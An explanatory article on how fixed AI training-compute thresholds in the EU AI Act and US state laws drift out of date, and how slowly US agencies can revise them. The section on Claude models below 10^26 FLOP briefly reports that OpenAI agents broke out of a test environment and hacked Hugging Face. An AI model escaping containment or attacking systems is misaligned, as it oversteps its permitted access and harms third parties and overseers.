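# The pacing problem and the legal limits on how fast agencies can revise AI technical thresholds

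## What is the pacing problem, and which AI thresholds does it affect?

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law governing it can change. Scholars have used the phrase about biotechnology, nanotechnology, the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The problem is unusually concrete in AI law because several recent statutes cover models based on a single number, the amount of computation used to train them. Developers can change how they train a model within months, but changing the number may take legislation or a long administrative procedure, and a court may then set the result aside.

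### Where the idea comes from

Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, wrote the best-known statement of the pacing problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). He argued that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. If he is right, the gap between technology and law would widen even if legislators were diligent.

The term "pacing problem" owes much to a 2011 volume edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, found two faults. Many legal frameworks were written as if society and technology would not change, so they include no process for updates. Meanwhile, the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. On this account,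 both faults widen the gap between technology and the law, so a faster agency would close only part of it.

Writers on AI policy now treat the same worry as a premise that needs little defence. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) of "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and gives this as a reason to start with transparency duties.

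The pacing problem differs from the Collingridge dilemma, though people often confuse the two. The dilemma takes its name from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, regulators can control it easily, but nobody knows what harms it will cause. By the time the harms are clear, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing course is difficult. This dilemma would remain even if a legislature could amend its laws overnight, because legislators would still not know early on what to write. The pacing problem can arise even when regulators have all the knowledge they need. Everyone may agree that a threshold is wrong, but it still binds until the amending procedure is complete.

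Compute thresholds have both problems. The threshold of 10^26 operations now used throughout American law first appeared in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The drafters were guessing where serious risk would begin. Regulators have to go through a legal procedure before they can change the threshold to reflect anything they have learned since.

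### The objection that most law adapts by itself

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, disputes the idea that law generally lags behind technology. In several papers, including *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argues that it is inaccurate to describe the two as being in a race. Most legal rules do not mention a technology, and they continue to apply when a new one arrives. For example, a murder statute does not list weapons, and the duty to take reasonable care applied to drivers of horse carts and then to drivers of cars without new legislation.

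Bennett Moses accepts that technological change causes legal problems, and she sorts them into four kinds: new conduct may need a new rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may no longer serve any purpose. Each kind needs a different remedy, and complaints that the law is slow tend to obscure which one is needed.

A good deal of AI law supports the objection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility that a court hearing a negligence claim could treat a model's training compute as evidence of whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. The court would not need a statutory threshold to do this, and a judge in 2030 would consider what was foreseeable in 2030.

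Even the new statutes on advanced AI consist largely of duties that change as best practice changes. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must publish a safety framework that incorporates national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice, and must review it at least once a year.

Courts cannot adapt the definition that determines who owes those duties in the same way. A judge can interpret "best practices" in light of present conditions, but cannot read 10^26 as 10^25, however good the argument for doing so. The precise number lets a developer check whether it is covered, but also removes the room for interpretation that Bennett Moses relies on. The rule then becomes overinclusive, covering models that do not pose the targeted risk, or underinclusive, missing models that do, which is one of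 the problems she lists.

The pacing complaint is strongest against fixed numbers for technical inputs, such as compute thresholds. The RAISE Act also uses figures to define a catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Inflation will erode the dollar amount, but advances in AI won't make these figures outdated, because they measure harm directly. A compute threshold measures an input, and the danger posed by a given amount of compute depends on the state of the art.

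### What training compute measures, and why legislators use it

Developers train an AI model by using chips to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second.

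A common rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For a language model of the usual design,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need roughly 290 days to get through it. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take the same chips 29 days.

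Legislators want to regulate models that can do dangerous things, and they use compute as a measurable proxy for capability. Scaling laws, the observed mathematical relationships between compute and performance, support this choice. As developers add compute, along with parameters and data, a model's errors on material it has not seen fall along a fairly smooth curve.

Practical abilities improve less smoothly as compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could do almost no arithmetic until performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, compute gives a reasonable first estimate of what a model can do overall, but it predicts particular abilities poorly.

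The practical advantages of compute thresholds probably matter as much as the science behind them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and so know whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so universities and small companies stay below the threshold without a special exemption.

The alternative to a numerical threshold is to describe the danger in words. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 used both approaches. Its general definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A definition like this can stay relevant as technology changes, but developers cannot be sure before training, or even after it, whether it covers their model. The order therefore used a numerical threshold for its reporting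 requirements.

A compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules built on nested proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which makes a fixed threshold underinclusive. Cheaper computing can make it overinclusive, as large training runs become common and the law begins to cover unremarkable models.

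Maldonado adds two more ways that models can avoid a compute threshold. A developer can distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its behaviour but takes a fraction of the compute to train. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a measure of training compute leaves out. Two models with the same abilities can therefore face different rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts most of these limitations and recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

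There is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The American state laws count the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A change in counting practice can therefore put a model over a threshold even if the threshold stays the same.

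### Statute, regulation and guidance

A compute threshold can sit in a statute, in a regulation or in guidance, and its place determines who can change it.

**Statute.** A number in a statute is the legislature's to change. In the United States that is Congress or a state legislature, and in the European Union it is the Parliament and the Council, acting on a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. Legislation is the slowest of the routes and gives opponents the most chances to stop a change. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy, and that several of the legal challenges that can defeat an agency's definition cannot be brought against it.

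**Regulation.** An agency can set or change a threshold by regulation if a statute gives it that power. Agencies usually have more technical expertise than legislators and can act more often. A regulation can clarify a statutory definition or fill in its details, but it generally cannot override one. If the legislature has written 10^26 into the definitions and delegated no power to alter it, the agency cannot change that number.

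An agency can also issue guidance on what it thinks the law means or how it intends to apply it. US agencies can generally issue and rewrite guidance without the notice-and-comment procedure required for binding rules, so this is the quickest way to revise a threshold. But guidance does not bind courts or developers in the way a rule does. For example, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission can revise that figure by publishing new guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

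The AI Act is formally an EU "regulation", but it counts as a statute here because the Parliament and the Council enacted it.

A definition can also span two levels. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027 onwards, but only the legislature could have changed the definition's $100 million cost floor. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, which the department was then to update regularly. Presidents can easily issue and revoke executive orders. President Trump revoked this one on returning to office in 2025, but the state laws still use its 10^26 figure.

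### The thresholds as of late 2026

The European threshold has applied since August 2, 2025, under Article 51 of the EU AI Act. The Act treats a model above it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, unless the developer shows otherwise.

California was the first state to act. Its governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The code text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) above the compute threshold. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with a law that also takes effect on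 January 1, 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same definition as the California and New York laws.

At the federal level there is so far only a proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry, the bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026.

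| Law or bill | Training compute | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | EU statute; the Commission can amend the number by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | State statute |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | State statute |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | State statute |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Bill in Congress; a Commerce Department official could raise the number by regulation |

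In Europe, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Both the developer and the Commission therefore have some way around the number if it becomes outdated. In the three American state laws, by contrast, the compute figure determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model. As their definitions now read, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside all three, however capable it is.

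## How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold becomes overinclusive as developers use more compute for training, and underinclusive as researchers get more capability from each FLOP. Growth in training compute is fairly well measured, but estimates of the efficiency gains vary enormously.

### Growth in training runs

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the nonprofit Epoch AI last updated on November 5, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and a threshold equal to today's largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run in about 17 months.

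Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5× a year since 2023.

The 5× figure is an average over six years, and growth may have slowed recently. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so there may well be larger runs. But in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI says he thinks capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

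Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of that money pays for experiments to find better training methods, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes as a step labs take before committing to a large run.

The trend also cannot last indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, but continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, and a lab that already used most of the supply could not grow much faster than that for long.

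### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it could not rule out another 22. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 must be higher. Three models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative. Eight others have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

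Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) gave a median projection of 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then estimated how many models would pass each threshold by assuming that the other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. Varying the assumptions from less to more aggressive gave 10 to 80 models for 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030.

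Finding only three known models doesn't show that the projection of 30 was wrong by a factor of ten, because the public list is more than a year old and the labs treat training compute as a trade secret. The projection counts only notable models. It also counts a base model and its later variants once, so a law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more.

The projections also suggest that raising the threshold once would not help for long. Models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than models above 10^26, and their number still passes 100 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

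Counting models probably overstates the burden on the industry, because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only a dozen developers. The Center for Data Innovation also points out that California reserves its strictest rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that crosses 10^26 FLOP has fewer duties.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

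Underinclusion depends instead on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although Ho argues that much of it comes from better training data.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an early estimate, used 231 language models and looked only at pre-training. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

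Later work used a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability C with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. The central estimates were Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give exp(1.77), or about 6 times less compute each year.

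The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. They estimated a rate of 4× a year from the Llama 2 family and 20× from the Llama 3.1 family, and their overall range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was higher because it included post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracked the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. This rate is arguably the most relevant to underinclusion, since a dangerous model can come from whichever developer needs the least compute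 to build it. Gundlach held data and model size fixed in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and found much slower progress.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, at fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | Pre-training | About 3× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, excluding distilled ones | 6× (1× to 50×) |
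| Ho | All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | The cheapest model at each capability level | 20× expected (2× to 200×) |

These rates may also depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and could account for less than 10× of it. Other innovations in the literature added less than another 10×. Much of the remainder seems to come from innovations that help more as compute increases. In an example Ho gives from their experiments, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3× more efficient than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26× more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at much larger scales, efficiency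 gains near a legal threshold could be bigger than small experiments suggest. They could also slow if training runs stop growing.

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods point to it.

### Distillation and reasoning models

Distillation can produce a much larger drop in training compute in a single step. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. If a developer could do the same with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the copy's own training would take 3 × 10^24, well below even the European threshold. DistilBERT was a small language model, so this is only a rough guide for today's models.

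Reasoning models have also changed the relationship between training compute and ability. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A training threshold doesn't count the computing used to run these models, which is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models become about 3× more efficient each year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition. A user with a fixed budget can therefore have a small model reason for longer each year without bringing it closer to the threshold.

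### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in a post on X that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. They included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", according to a commenter who quoted the post under *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Some models used considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, so it is close to how American state laws count compute.

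This is the clearest evidence so far that a 10^26 threshold can miss leading models, but it comes from the company itself and outsiders cannot check it. It also covers most, but not all, of the models. The commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California law, even though many of its models are not frontier models.

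McCandlish concluded from the figures that regulators should also look at what models can do, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. He said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

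He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for the law's failure to cover an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold may not be the same as the compute threshold, so this incident is weaker evidence than the Claude figures.

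Other technical measures also miss some gains in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits based on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Loss would reflect efficiency gains in pre-training that a FLOP count misses, but it would not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of how to write code and solve science problems.

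### The drift formula

A simple formula connects these rates to legal delay. Suppose that the right threshold today is T, and that it changes by a factor of g each year. It will be g × T after one year, g² × T after two, and g^L × T after L years. If the revision lag is L years, the law keeps the old number for all that time, so by the end

error = g^L

If the agency chose the new number using evidence from the start of the procedure, that number will already be wrong by a factor of g^L on the day it takes effect.

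| Revision lag | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7× | 2× |
| Two years | 9× | 16× |
| Four years | 81× | 256× |

Both values of g are fairly cautious. Three is close to Epoch AI's estimate of efficiency gains in pre-training, and four is the bottom of its range for growth in training compute. At Epoch's central estimate of 5× growth per year, the error would be 25× after two years and 625× after four.

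If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four.

The formula also gives the longest acceptable delay. To keep the threshold within a factor of two of the right value, a regulator would have to finish a revision in under eight months if g is 3, and in six months if g is 4. An ordinary US rulemaking commonly takes longer. Keeping the threshold within a factor of ten allows 25 months if g is 3 and 20 months if g is 4.

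Uncertainty about g also compounds over the delay, so Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year becomes 4× to 2,500× over two years. The formula also assumes a steady rate, but McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

### Why the two failures need opposite corrections

A threshold has to rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the largest ones, but it has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability and that ability takes less compute to achieve. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to be 2.5 × 10^27 to match 5× annual growth in training runs, or 1.1 × 10^25 to match 3× annual efficiency gains. These thresholds differ by a factor of 225, and a faster procedure would not help a regulator choose between them.

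The choice depends on what the law is for. The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to cover relatively few models, so it sees a list of 200 as a failure. But a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. If the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, all 200 might be dangerous and belong on the list.

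The same disagreement appears in the debate over a federal threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for 10^25 FLOP and that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects. He says this threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and is about one-hundredth the level of leading models. That would put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the compute used for most of the 2026 Claude models. Both figures could be right if other labs train much larger models than Anthropic does, but regulators can't tell from public data.

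## How long does a US agency need to change a number in a rule?

A US agency that wants to change a number in a binding rule should expect to take one to four years. The legal minimum is much shorter, and agencies sometimes finish within months. Some federal rules already contain compute thresholds, including the Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese technology, which took effect in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold by regulation, which would normally require the procedure described here.

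### From draft to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out the basic procedure in 5 U.S.C. 553. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. It considers them, publishes the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. An agency could complete these steps in about three months. Later statutes, presidential orders and court decisions account for most of the time beyond that.

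Agencies start work on a rule long before they propose it. To change a compute threshold, staff would have to explain why the old number no longer works, choose a new one, and estimate how many developers it would cover and what compliance would cost them. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that this early work has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the process. Agency officials said two general requirements were especially demanding. These were the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which concerns effects on small businesses, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which concerns new demands for information. The Paperwork Reduction Act would matter for AI because compute thresholds often trigger reporting duties.

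If the rule is "significant", the agency then sends the draft to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. A rule is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues. A new compute threshold would probably meet the second test even if it covered only a dozen companies. OIRA generally has 90 days to review a draft. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* (Crews, 2025) puts the usual review at roughly two and a half months. Some reviews take far longer. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years at OIRA. OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's 2009 sample, and ten of them changed as a result, five in the text of the regulation.

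Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were exempt from this review until President Trump extended it to them in February 2025.

The APA sets no minimum length for the comment period that follows, but the executive order that governs OIRA review recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The agency then has to answer every material comment, revise the rule and usually send it back to OIRA. Transportation Department officials told GAO they needed about a year and a half from the close of comments to the final rule.

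A major rule, roughly one with a $100 million effect, then has to wait 60 days before taking effect under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The 60 days start when the Federal Register publishes the rule or when both houses of Congress receive it, whichever is later, and both houses require paper copies. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued under President Biden had effective dates that were too early, with no exception claimed.

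During this period Congress can cancel the rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. Congress has overturned 42 rules this way since 1996. The agency then cannot reissue the rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so a failed revision could leave the agency worse off than no revision.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions disapproving their own agencies' rules, so the risk of disapproval comes after an election. A rule that reaches Congress late in a session stays open to disapproval in the next one. Revesz, who ran OIRA at the time, describes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025) how the Biden administration pushed to finish its priority rules earlier than usual in its last year, partly for this reason. An agency that starts a two-year revision in the third year of a presidency may therefore finish too late to protect the revision from disapproval.

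### When the final number differs from the proposal

An agency can change a proposed rule after reading the comments, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. This means that interested parties should have been able to anticipate the change. If they could not, the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied this test to a number in 2005. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had proposed a minimum air speed of 300 feet per minute in certain mine tunnels, but its final rule set a maximum of 500. The court threw out the maximum because the proposal gave no warning of one. In 2009 the same court rejected a change in quantity alone. The federal railroad regulator had proposed to give parties in rate disputes one year of traffic data, but its final rule gave them four.

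If an agency proposes to raise a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and commenters persuade it to lower the threshold to 10^25 instead, a court would probably expect a second round of comment. Such a reversal could easily happen, since growth in training runs is a reason to raise the threshold and gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. The agency can protect itself by proposing a range or asking for views on several specific numbers, but it then has to analyse the costs and benefits of each.

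An agency may also have to reopen the comment period if it bases its final number on an estimate of algorithmic progress that came out after the proposal. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, points out that courts expect a proposal to identify every study and data source on which the agency relies. Estimates of algorithmic progress change several times a year.

### How long rules have taken

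GAO's 2009 report has the most useful breakdown, although its sample is small. GAO randomly chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008, and asked the agencies when work on each had begun. The rules took just over four years on average, with a range of eight months to almost 14 years.

| Agency (four rules each) | Average years before the proposal | Average years from proposal to final rule | Total |
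|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Transportation Department | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

Two very slow food and drug rules raise the average, but the median is about 3.4 years. The starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates.

One of the 16, the Transportation Department's update of its fuel economy standards for light trucks, closely resembles a threshold revision. The department could draw on revisions going back to the 1970s, but it still needed 20 months to produce a proposal and eight more to finish. If the right compute threshold changes by 3× a year, a threshold chosen at the start of that process would be off by a factor of 13 when the rule was published.

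### Has rulemaking ossified?

Many legal scholars believe that rulemaking has become far slower than it needs to be, and call this ossification. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, made the best-known case. His *Some Thoughts on “Deossifying” the Rulemaking Process* (1992) described rulemaking as so burdened by procedures, analysis and outside review that agencies had begun looking for ways around it.

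Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this account against the roughly 2,700 rules that the Interior Department put through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. The department finished about 80% of the rules proposed before 1976 within 200 days of the proposal. For rules proposed later, when ossification had supposedly set in, it finished only about 40% in that time, 65% within a year, and 90% within roughly two years.

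The department did slow down, but it also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. It turned nearly 88% of its proposals into final rules, compared with nearly 89% before. Fewer than 1% took five years or more, a delay McGarity had found troubling. The Yackees concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was fairly weak. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they had also found little sign of ossification in rules from across the federal government.

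Pierce, who teaches administrative law at George Washington University, had two main objections. The first was that the Yackees measured time from the proposal, although much of the work comes earlier. He cites a study of 90 EPA rulemakings by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, which found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. If Interior's rules followed that pattern, most would have taken six to eight years in total instead of under two.

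He also argues that the Yackees tested the wrong claim. Most federal rules are routine, and he agrees that agencies can issue those quickly. He is concerned with the hundred or so each year that have large economic effects and provoke serious opposition. Some of the Yackees' data support him. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules, which depend on complex science and often provoke political fights.

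Pierce's evidence has gaps too. He concedes that nobody had systematically measured how long a large set of economically significant rules took from start to finish. It is also unclear which procedure causes the delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no meaningful link between White House review and how long a rulemaking took. Controversial rules might take years because they are controversial, in which case removing a procedural step would save less time than critics of that step expect.

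Newer evidence comes from the states, which matter here because only they have enacted laws on frontier models so far. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. Their answers suggest that state agencies issue plenty of rules despite many of the same constraints. This gives some hope that a state agency could revise a compute threshold if it had the power to, but no agency in California, New York or Illinois does.

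A compute threshold would probably fall into Pierce's contested group. Developers already disagree publicly about 10^25 and 10^26, the science is unsettled, and each side has money to litigate. But an agency revising a single number wouldn't have to design a regulatory program. Two to three years seems a reasonable guess for a contested revision, though one year is possible if the agency's leaders make it a priority.

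A determined administration can go faster still. In March 2025 the agency that runs federal health insurance programs proposed new rules for the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and issued the final version that June. But 21 states sued in July. In August 2026, Gorton (2026) ruled partly for each side in *State of California v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr*, by which time the lawsuit had lasted about four times as long as the rulemaking.

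### The shortcuts

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for good cause, when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It also exempts some rules altogether, including those on military and foreign affairs, which has left agencies freer to change export controls quickly.

Agencies usually invoke good cause by issuing an interim final rule. The rule takes effect before the agency invites comments, and the agency may then revise it. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 116 were interim final rules with no earlier proposal, and agencies cited good cause for 82. Many dealt with the Covid-19 pandemic. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued only two to ten major rules a year without a proposal.

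An earlier GAO review found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the newer review, which counted only interim and direct final rules. Still, agencies skip the proposal often enough that one with an outdated threshold would consider doing so.

Courts read the good cause exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a manufacturer was about to run out of the emissions credits that let it sell engines above the EPA's nitrogen oxide limit. The EPA issued an interim final rule letting the company keep selling the engines if it paid a penalty. Competitors sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule less than five months after the EPA issued it, finding no emergency beyond the manufacturer's own commercial problem.

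An agency also cannot rely on urgency that it created. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the highway safety regulator's good cause claim for suspending an increase in fuel economy penalties, in part because the agency's own delay had caused the deadline pressure.

These cases would make it hard to use good cause for routine updates to a compute threshold. An agency could hardly call the number's drift an emergency when it is expected and its approximate size is known in advance. The agency would have a better argument if a model below the threshold turned out to be able to help people make biological weapons. Even then, it would have to explain why it couldn't wait for comments.

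An agency might also be able to skip public comment on a new threshold if comment is "unnecessary." GAO found in 2012 that agencies use this exception for technical corrections and for rules whose content a statute dictates, because comments could not change the result. A threshold might qualify if Congress had written the formula and the agency only had to do the arithmetic, but it would not qualify if the agency had to choose among estimates of algorithmic progress.

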